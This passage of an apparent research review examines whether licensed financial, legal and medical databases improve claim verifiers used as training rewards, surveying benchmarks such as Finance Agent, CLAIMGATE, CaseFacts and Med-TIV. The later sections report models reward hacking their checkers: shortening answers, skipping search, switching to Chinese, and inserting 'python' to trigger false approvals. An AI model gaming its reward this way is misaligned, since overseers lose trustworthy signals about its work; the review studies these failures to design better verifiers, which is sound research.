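Another possible explanation is that the 636 questions were harder than the rest, or that the model answered some of the others correctly from memory. The model declined to answer in small trials without data tools, which is some evidence against memory. The relevance judgements could also be wrong, since they came from GPT-4o mini too. Until a person checks a sample of the answers, the 50% is not a usable estimate. Even the 69.7% is probably too high, because the grader passed about 61% of the financial-statement answers for which the tools had found nothing relevant.

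The grader's leniency also helps explain the paper's highest figure. On questions that needed several kinds of calculation, the grader accepted 80.4% of the 204 answers with relevant material. That is higher than the rate for financial statements overall, although these questions should be harder. An answer with several parts has more chances to match the reference "partially".

A verifier with the same rule would be dangerous because it would approve claims that are only partly true. If a company's revenue reached $10 billion but its profit margin didn't double, the verifier would still approve the claim that both happened. Most verifiers avoid much of this risk by splitting a claim into parts before checking it.

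The researchers also told the model to assume fiscal 2023 whenever a question didn't mention a period, because most of the reports behind the questions covered that year. The assumption suits this dataset, but a verifier that applied it to an undated claim from 2025 would check the wrong year. The verifier should instead use the date of the text the claim comes from, or abstain if it can't find one.

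The experiment did not compare the commercial feed with web search or the company reports. It shows that a weak model can get many figures from such a feed, but not how many of them it could have found without one.

### Newer models on the open web

The models Kim and Huang tested date from late 2025, and better ones might find more on the web and so need a feed less. Later benchmarks test newer models, but most don't include a run with a licensed feed. *FinFIRST* (2026), for example, gives 15 model configurations web search, page visits and Python for 123 questions about finding and sourcing financial information.

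*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the Chinese AI developer StepFun that uses a professional data service as the answer key. The benchmark stores each question with a short program that queries the service every day for the current answer. Six models with ordinary web search matched the service's answer on 70.9% to 76.7% of the questions.

That is close to what GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved without Daloopa's database, though the benchmarks are too different for a direct comparison. Many of Wang and colleagues' questions ask for the latest value of something, such as a price or a top shareholder, and they cover mainland Chinese, Hong Kong and US markets. The service's definitions determine which answers count as correct, so an agent could fail because a website calculates a ratio differently. Still, roughly a quarter of the answers didn't match, which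 suggests that newer models haven't made professional data redundant for this kind of question.

The answers to 70% of the questions changed over three consecutive days, and an answer saved one day was wrong the next for more than half of the questions. A verifier that checks prices or holdings would therefore risk errors if it reused past results to save on query fees. It could instead store the query, as this benchmark does, and rerun it for each check.

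### From single figures to an analyst's work

Most of what a financial analyst writes isn't a single figure from a filing. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) asked models 537 questions, from looking up one quarter's revenue to estimating how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions. Models did best on the simple retrieval questions. Vals AI then replaced the easier categories, and its *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst.

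The agents in the second version have six tools. They can search EDGAR (the US regulator's free archive of company filings), search the web, download pages, query the downloaded text, do arithmetic and look up past share prices. None of these tools is a licensed feed of company accounts. By late October 2026 the best overall score was 65.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table gives the best score by any model in each category.

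| Category | Best score |
|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% |
| Adjustments to reported figures | 60.5% |
| Comparison of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Past acquisitions | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

Vals AI has since replaced this version too. Its *Vals Index* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.2 leading on version 2.1 in late November with 69.5%.

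These scores are not comparable with the 90% for single figures in Kim and Huang's test, because here an answer gets zero if it fails any check the graders consider essential. But errors do add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten independent steps without an error only 35% of the time.

A verifier can avoid some of this accumulation if the answer shows its working, because it can then look up each input separately, redo the arithmetic with ordinary code, and identify any step that went wrong. If the answer gives only a conclusion, such as that a company is worth $4 billion, the verifier has to build its own valuation, and a different result might only reflect different assumptions.

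A verifier can get correct figures from a data feed and still reach the wrong verdict if it doesn't follow the convention for calculating a ratio. One of the questions from Vals AI concerns the share of premiums that Centene, a US health insurer, spends on medical care. Insurers may owe customers a rebate if that share is too low, and the minimum for some types of plan is 85%. In 2020 Centene had medical costs of $86.3 billion and premium revenue of $100.1 billion, which gives 86.2%. A verifier that divided by "premium and service revenues" of $103.8 billion instead would get 83.1% and reject the true claim that Centene's overall ratio was above 85%.

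The claim that Centene therefore owed no rebates would need another source, because the rules apply to individual plans. Centene had set aside $238 million for rebates at the end of 2020 even though its overall ratio was high enough.

*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu et al., 2026) provides some evidence that access to data isn't the main obstacle in work of this kind. Financial experts wrote 220 research requests and 11,543 criteria for grading the answers, and reviewers confirmed that the evidence for every criterion was available without a paywall. The best system, which belongs to the researchers' employer, Samaya AI, still met only 56% of the criteria. The best general model, Claude Fable 5, met 49%.

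Samaya's system met 80% of the essential criteria on the easiest third of the requests and 37% on the hardest third. The easy requests include questions such as how many people US Steel employs. One of the hardest was for a list of all biotech companies worth more than $10 billion that had late-stage trial results in 2025, ranked by how much analysts disagree about their share prices.

Zhang and colleagues also write that recent models have largely mastered benchmarks that only require retrieving figures from filings. The web-only results in Kim and Huang's test were lower, at about 70%, perhaps because nearly half of the questions concerned companies outside the US. Many of the older benchmarks either supply the documents or draw on US filings, which are free and easy to search.

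Public evidence can still be hard to collect. In the *FrontierFinance* requests that involve screening many companies, the best system met only 33% of the criteria. A feed might help most with these requests, since it can return every biotech above a certain value in one query, while an agent on the web has to find them one by one and may miss some without detecting it. A verifier has to do the same kind of screening to check a claim that a company is the largest, the cheapest or the only one of its kind. None of these benchmarks tested a feed on such requests.

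Cost also limits how a verifier could use agents like these. Gemini 4 Argon took 16 minutes and cost $4.38 per question on the second version of the Vals AI test. At that price, checking each of the 160,000 responses in the earlier training-run example once would cost about $700,000. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 60.6% at $0.77 per question, which would reduce the total to about $123,000. Looking up a single figure in Daloopa's database took the models 25 to 45 seconds with reasoning on, so a developer could check the inputs of many answers this way and run the full analysis on only a small sample.

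## Tests of verifiers given authoritative sources, and their use as training rewards

Researchers have also tested programs that check claims instead of answering questions. Nearly all of these verifiers rely on public sources such as statutes, PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia. One 2022 experiment included abstracts from a licensed database but didn't use the verdicts to train a model. These studies can measure how much a verifier gains from authoritative text and how often it still misjudges a claim when given the right text, but not how much access to a licensed database adds.

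### Checking spoken claims against official rules

CLAIMGATE listens to a conversation and checks what people say about the law or medicine. Forcha and colleagues designed it for situations such as a traffic stop, where a driver may misstate when police can search a car. The system's sources are public: Florida and Texas statutes, summaries of federal court decisions, and guidance from US health agencies.

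Software transcribes the speech, and two filters discard anything that doesn't look like a checkable claim. A search then retrieves five sections of law, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B) compares them with the claim, and ordinary code turns the comparison into a verdict. When Forcha and colleagues asked the same model for the verdict directly, serious errors (calling a true claim false or a false claim true) rose from 5 to 13. Ten of the 13 were true claims called false, mostly claims with a negative such as "can't" or "don't need", which forced the model to work through a double negative.

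The test used 141 claims about traffic stops. Without any rules to consult, the model made 20 serious errors and got 60% of the verdicts right. The full system made 5 serious errors and got 80% right.

| CLAIMGATE's verdict | True claims | False claims | Claims that no rule settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 58 | 4 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 39 | 0 |
| Not covered | 7 | 16 | 16 |

CLAIMGATE left 39 claims undecided, which was the right answer for 16 of them. For 13 of the other 23, the search missed the rule, and for the remaining 10, it found a relevant rule that the model didn't use.

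The verifier left 27% of the false claims undecided but only 11% of the true ones. Some of this difference could be chance, but it matters if the verdicts are used as a reward. A developer who passed every undecided claim would approve 20 of the 59 false claims (34%), while one who failed them all would reject 8 of the 66 true claims (12%). J, the average reward for true claims minus the average for false claims, is 0.65 if undecided claims pass and 0.81 if they fail.

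In three of the five serious errors, the model had the right rule but misread it. One was the alley speed limit error described earlier, which Forcha and colleagues note a simple comparison of numbers would have caught. The model also mistook a limit on rear-window tint for a ban and read a prohibition on blue lights, which has an exception, as permission. In the other two errors, it relied on the wrong rule. For example, it approved "you can't arrest me over a seatbelt ticket" by citing *Atwater v. Lago Vista*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite.

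When the model saw only a 75-word passage instead of the surrounding section, serious errors tripled to 15, mainly because a statute often defines its terms elsewhere in the section. Showing it ten rules instead of five raised accuracy to 85% but doubled serious errors to 10.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, corrected all five errors but made 13 new ones. It rejected the claim that Florida's legal limit for drunk driving is 0.08 because the statute calls 0.08 an "unlawful blood-alcohol level". The instructions had been tuned for the smaller model, so the larger one might do better with instructions tuned for it.

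The results were similar for 148 claims about allergies, with 5 serious errors when the model had official guidance and 20 when it didn't. Without the guidance, it often rejected recent advice, such as a 2023 change to the rules on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies. With the guidance, four of its five errors came from quoting the wrong sentence in the right passage. For example, it judged the claim "a mild cold is not a reason to skip a vaccine" using a warning about moderate or severe illness.

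Forcha and colleagues wrote the test claims themselves and checked them against the same collection that CLAIMGATE searches. Real claims would be messier, and more of them would fall outside the collection.

### Overruled cases and the open web

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tests whether a model can check everyday statements about US Supreme Court decisions. A person might say that the Court banned school prayer, while a summary of the decision says that officials may not compose an official state prayer. The model must label each claim as supported, refuted or overruled, using summaries of 3,299 cases from Oyez, a free archive about the Court.

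GPT-4o labelled 60.0% of 500 test claims correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search. The difference is 13 claims, so it may be due to chance. Both scores are poor, because 280 of the claims are supported and a program that always answered "supported" would score 56%.

Putta and colleagues attribute the lower scores to loosely related cases returned by the web search. The search also returned cases outside the set of 3,299, which lowered the score for finding evidence but doesn't explain the lower score for verdicts. The result is weak evidence about Westlaw or Lexis because the model searched the open web. The model, GPT-4o, is also far behind current ones.

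Training can improve a search limited to the right collection. A small search model's top five results included 54% of the relevant cases before training on these claims and 79% afterwards. The experiment measured only the search, so it doesn't show how many more verdicts GPT-4o would have got right with those results.

Overruled cases are difficult for a verifier because the old opinion still supports the claim, and the verifier has to find the later case that overruled it. The later opinion may use different words or concern different facts.

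Even labelling the test claims was hard. A language model compared about 199,000 pairs of similar claims from different cases and found 1,946 contradictions. It then used the cases' dates to judge whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. As a final check, the researchers looked at the outcome Oyez records for the later case, such as "reversed" or "remanded".

That check is weak because those words describe what the Supreme Court did with the lower court's judgment, not with its own precedent. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), for example, the Court overruled *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* while affirming the lower court. The human reviewers accepted 74% of the overruled claims they examined and about 90% of the others. The final test set has 43 overruled claims and doesn't count rulings that Congress later overrode with a new statute.

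A commercial citator directly records how later decisions treat a case, so a subscription should help most with this kind of legal claim, but the model in this study didn't have access to one.

### A medical verifier that learns to search

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier called Med-TIV to check worked answers to medical questions for errors, searching PubMed abstracts and textbooks as often as needed. During training, it received a reward when its verdict matched the example's label. The researchers dropped examples that the verifier always or never judged correctly, since it would learn nothing from them.

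In a test of Med-TIV, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 32 answers to each question. The final answer was the most common one among those that Med-TIV did not reject. The table shows the results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 61.0% | 73.2% |
| Most common of all the answers | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| Most common among the answers Med-TIV accepts | 75.3% | 76.0% |

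Med-TIV improved on simple voting by nine points for the smaller model but less than one point for the larger one. A verifier has less to correct when the answers are already good, and Med-TIV is a small model.

Search contributed little of this gain. In a separate comparison, training without search brought Qwen2.5-7B to 69.6%, and adding search brought it to 70.5%, a difference of about 12 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions. The medical model AlphaMed gained about the same amount from search.

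Exam questions mostly cover established knowledge that a model may have memorised, so they probably understate the value of looking things up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines. A point-of-care reference would fill some of those gaps.

A quarter of the MedQA answers were still wrong with Med-TIV. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, the smaller model improved only from 12% to 16%. These figures don't measure the verifier's error rate, because Med-TIV can't pick a correct answer if all 32 answers are wrong. Voting also hides individual mistakes, since one false approval rarely changes the most common answer. A training reward depends on each verdict separately, so those mistakes would affect it.

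### Changing the source but not the verifier

Two older experiments kept the verifier fixed and changed its sources of evidence. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (Stammbach, Zhang and Ash, 2022) tested Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Google results and 77 million scientific abstracts. About 61 million of the abstracts came from Scopus, a licensed database from the publisher Elsevier.

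The verifier did best with the source closest to the subject of the claims. For example, it correctly approved the claim that water vapour is the main greenhouse gas when given the abstracts, but couldn't reach a verdict when given Wikipedia. Combining all the sources usually worked no better than using the closest one, and sometimes worked worse. This suggests developers should check medical claims against a medical source instead of searching all the sources at once.

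Stammbach and colleagues didn't separate the Scopus abstracts from the other 16 million, so their experiment can't show what the licensed abstracts contributed. Scopus abstracts are also a less demanding test than UpToDate or Westlaw, because readers can often find the same abstracts free elsewhere.

*Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) compared PubMed, Wikipedia and Google as sources of evidence for checking four sets of health claims. PubMed gave slightly higher F1 scores for claims drawn from biomedical research, while Wikipedia gave higher scores for everyday health questions. F1 combines the share of "supported" verdicts that are right with the share of true claims that the verifier supports.

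These F1 scores are a poor measure of how well the verifier catches false claims. In HealthFC, the set of everyday health questions, 62% of the claims are true. A program that always answered "supported" would have an F1 of about 76, higher than the verifier's 72 with PubMed and about the same as its score with Wikipedia. The published figures are enough to calculate how many false claims the verifier approved. For PubMed and Wikipedia, the table uses the results from searches by meaning. The last column is for the verifier using the evidence supplied with each dataset.

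| Source of the claims | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google | Supplied evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research (SciFact) | 55% | 73% | 57% | 48% |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 69% | 60% | 78% | 45% |
| Everyday health questions (HealthFC) | 82% | 80% | 91% | 33% |
| Health claims on Twitter (CoVERT) | 74% | 71% | 64% | 62% |

The rates are high partly because the verifier could only answer "supported" or "refuted", and partly because it used a much weaker language model than a developer would choose today. The comparison between columns is more useful than the rates. For everyday health questions, replacing PubMed results with the supplied evidence reduced false approvals from 82% to 33%, even though the model was the same.

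Some of the PubMed failures came from abstracts that were relevant but didn't settle the question. For the claim that vitamin C prevents colds, the PubMed search returned a passage about the duration and severity of colds, and the verifier approved the claim. Wikipedia cited a systematic review that found no preventive effect, and with that evidence the verifier rejected the claim. For the claim that ginkgo relieves tinnitus, PubMed returned a 1998 abstract reporting that people use ginkgo for that purpose, while Wikipedia reported that systematic reviews had found no evidence that it works.

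In both cases, the useful source was one where somebody had already weighed the research. UpToDate's editors do the same work under closer expert control, so these results indirectly support paying for a source like it, though they also show that a free summary is sometimes enough.

### When a medical checker supplies the reward

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), Ji, Kwak and colleagues used four checkers to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical questions. The model could search PubMed abstracts, textbooks, and a clinical reference called StatPearls. None of these came from a commercial feed such as UpToDate's.

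The reward was

R = B × (1 + C) + P

where B measures how well the answer matches a reference answer and whether it is long enough, C is the checker's score, and P is zero or a penalty for a missing answer tag or a very short answer. To compute C, the checker splits the answer into claims. Each supported claim counts 1, each contradicted claim −1.5 and each neutral claim 0, weighted by the checker's confidence, and C is the average. An answer with full support earns double its base score. If the checker calls every claim neutral, C is 0 and the reward no longer depends on the evidence.

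| Checker | How it judges claims | Claims marked supported | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Compares the probabilities that a medical language model gives each label | 0% | 0.599 |
| Classifier | Uses a small model trained on pairs of clinical sentences | 54% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | Has GPT-4o-mini split the answer, then uses the likelihood method | 76% | 0.565 |
| GPT | Has GPT-4o-mini split the answer and judge the claims | 86% | 0.591 |

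BERTScore measures answer quality here by how close an answer is in meaning to one written by a physician. The untrained model scored 0.538.

The likelihood checker failed, labeling 97% to 99% of claims neutral. One cause was that the system cut each set of search results to 256 tokens, which left only one or two sentences. Allowing 768 tokens raised the share of claims labeled supported from 0% to 36%. Splitting the answers into cleaner claims added only two points, while having GPT-4o-mini judge the claims raised the share to between 66% and 78%. The classifier worked without any of these changes.

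The GPT checker gave a usable signal at first, but the model learned to raise its score without improving its answers. It cut its average answer from 394 characters to 130, because shorter answers contain fewer claims for the checker to contradict. When Ji and colleagues penalised short answers, the model answered from memory without searching in 98% of cases, so they added a bonus for searching. The model later began answering in Chinese, which the checker's English instructions weren't designed for, until the researchers instructed the model to use English.

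After all these fixes, the checker marked every claim as supported, but answer quality was only 0.601. A better database would not have prevented the short answers, because UpToDate supports a safe, uninformative sentence just as well as PubMed does.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker with a moderate approval rate trains better answers than a lenient one, but the evidence is thin. They ran each configuration once and accept that the gap between 0.600 and 0.591 could be noise. The model trained with the collapsed checker also scored 0.599, even though that checker's verdicts gave it nothing to learn from. Most of the improvement over the untrained model must therefore have come from other parts of the training, such as rewarding good matches and requiring a fixed answer format.

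BERTScore is also a poor measure of accuracy, since an answer with the wrong dose can still closely resemble the physician's. The study provides stronger evidence about how rewards fail than about which checker makes a model more accurate.

The share of claims the classifier marked as supported also differed between the models it was used to train. It was 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85% for Qwen3-4B, which didn't learn the same tricks. A developer therefore can't choose a checker by its accuracy on a fixed test alone. It makes more sense to check its verdicts on answers from the model being trained, and to repeat this as the model changes.

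### Rewarding faithfulness to the source

A model can answer correctly while ignoring the evidence it retrieved. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage this with a reward method called VERITAS. They trained a search model on general-knowledge questions, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the source.

VERITAS mainly rewarded the model for matching the correct answer, with a smaller reward when its reasoning after a search made proper use of the results. Asking a large language model to judge every step would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller judge on most of a set of 27,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This judge agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples.

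| Training | Faithful use of search results | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 61% | 43.1% |
| Faithfulness reward from the start | 77% | 43.3% |
| Faithfulness reward added gradually after the first pass | 70% | 44.7% |

Xu and colleagues got the best accuracy by letting the model explore different ways of finding answers before they added the extra reward. When they used the extra reward from the start, the model became more faithful but hardly more accurate, which they regard as reward hacking. They gave the extra reward a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer, and larger weights reduced accuracy.

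The gain in accuracy was only 1.6 points, but three more training runs gave similar results, so it is probably real. The method depends on an answer key, which keeps the model from producing faithful but useless reasoning. A developer who used a licensed database because no answer key exists would lose that protection. A model that faithfully follows a 2018 article will also repeat any claims in it that have since become outdated.

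### Errors that slow training and errors that steer it

Gupta and Joshi partly base their conclusion about errors that a model can learn to trigger on experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the reward. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the reward for 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when every reward was right. The model couldn't predict which rewards would be wrong, so correct answers still received higher rewards on average.

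In another experiment, the verifier wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier, because the model learned to write "python" instead of solving the problem. A rule that rewarded such a trigger only half the time didn't have this effect, because the average reward for using it was too low.

Other errors follow a pattern that the model can't exploit. When researchers replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell gradually, by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. An outdated database that matches what the model learned in training might have a similar effect.

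A verifier that reads a licensed database would make each kind of error. If it misses a passage because of an unlucky search query, the same claim may pass next time, so the error is close to random. But a model can learn to exploit two weaknesses described earlier, mislabelled fiscal years and a rule that passes claims the verifier can't find in the database. CLAIMGATE's errors suggest that a model could also leave out exceptions if the verifier tends to miss them.

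Gupta and Joshi also report a medical test in which language models graded answers against a list of criteria. As training continued under a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a stronger grader. Language-model graders can also disagree with physicians about which answers are best, so specialists still need to check some of a strong grader's work.

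Most of this research concerns mathematics and small models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The distinction between random and exploitable errors should also apply in law and medicine, but the specific rates may not.

### Would licensed text help if the reader stays the same?

A subscription changes the text a verifier can find, but the same language model still compares that text with the claim. One argument against paying for a subscription is that CLAIMGATE made no fewer serious errors when it always had the right legal rule, although its accuracy rose from 80% to 86%. In the allergy test, making sure the verifier had the right passage raised accuracy by only one point and left five serious errors. The verifier in the 2024 comparison still approved 33% to 62% of false claims when given the evidence.

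A verifier with access to a licensed database such as Westlaw would still have to find the right passage, and its search could fail there as it does on the web. A developer with a fixed budget might gain more by using a stronger model to read the documents, or by showing that model more of each document, than by licensing a database.

The same verifier's error rate can change with the text it is given, because some texts are easier to judge from than others. A verifier can tell whether ginkgo helps tinnitus more easily from a clear recommendation based on the available trials than from an abstract saying only that patients use it. The best evidence for this is that false approvals on everyday health questions fell from 82% to 33% when only the source text changed. A database subscription would probably produce a smaller improvement, because people had chosen the text for each claim, and with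 a database the verifier would depend on search results.

The strongest case for a licensed source is that a verifier can't make up for missing evidence by reading better. In the earlier calculation, missing evidence accounted for 47 of the 55 false approvals under the passing rule. As language models improve, they should misread less, so missing evidence would account for a larger share of the remaining errors. A model trained with the verifier's reward can also learn to exploit missing evidence. A source that covers more of the dangerous drug interactions, or shows that a later court overruled a case, would give that model fewer chances to make unchecked claims.

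This argument is weaker where free sources are already good. A better model may also find more on the open web, as the financial tests suggested. The database would help with training only if its licence permits that use and the developer doesn't automatically reward claims the verifier can't find.

A developer could limit the cost by searching free sources first and consulting the paid database only when they don't settle the claim. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar method in mathematics, where a small second verifier examined only the answers that the first had rejected. The second verifier improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. But searching free sources first would miss false claims that those sources had wrongly confirmed, such as one based on an overruled case.

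Occasional checks may not be enough once a model has found an exploit. In the experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards, using a fully trusted verifier on every tenth step reduced a permanent stall to a delay. Preventing a complete collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the words that had earned it false rewards.
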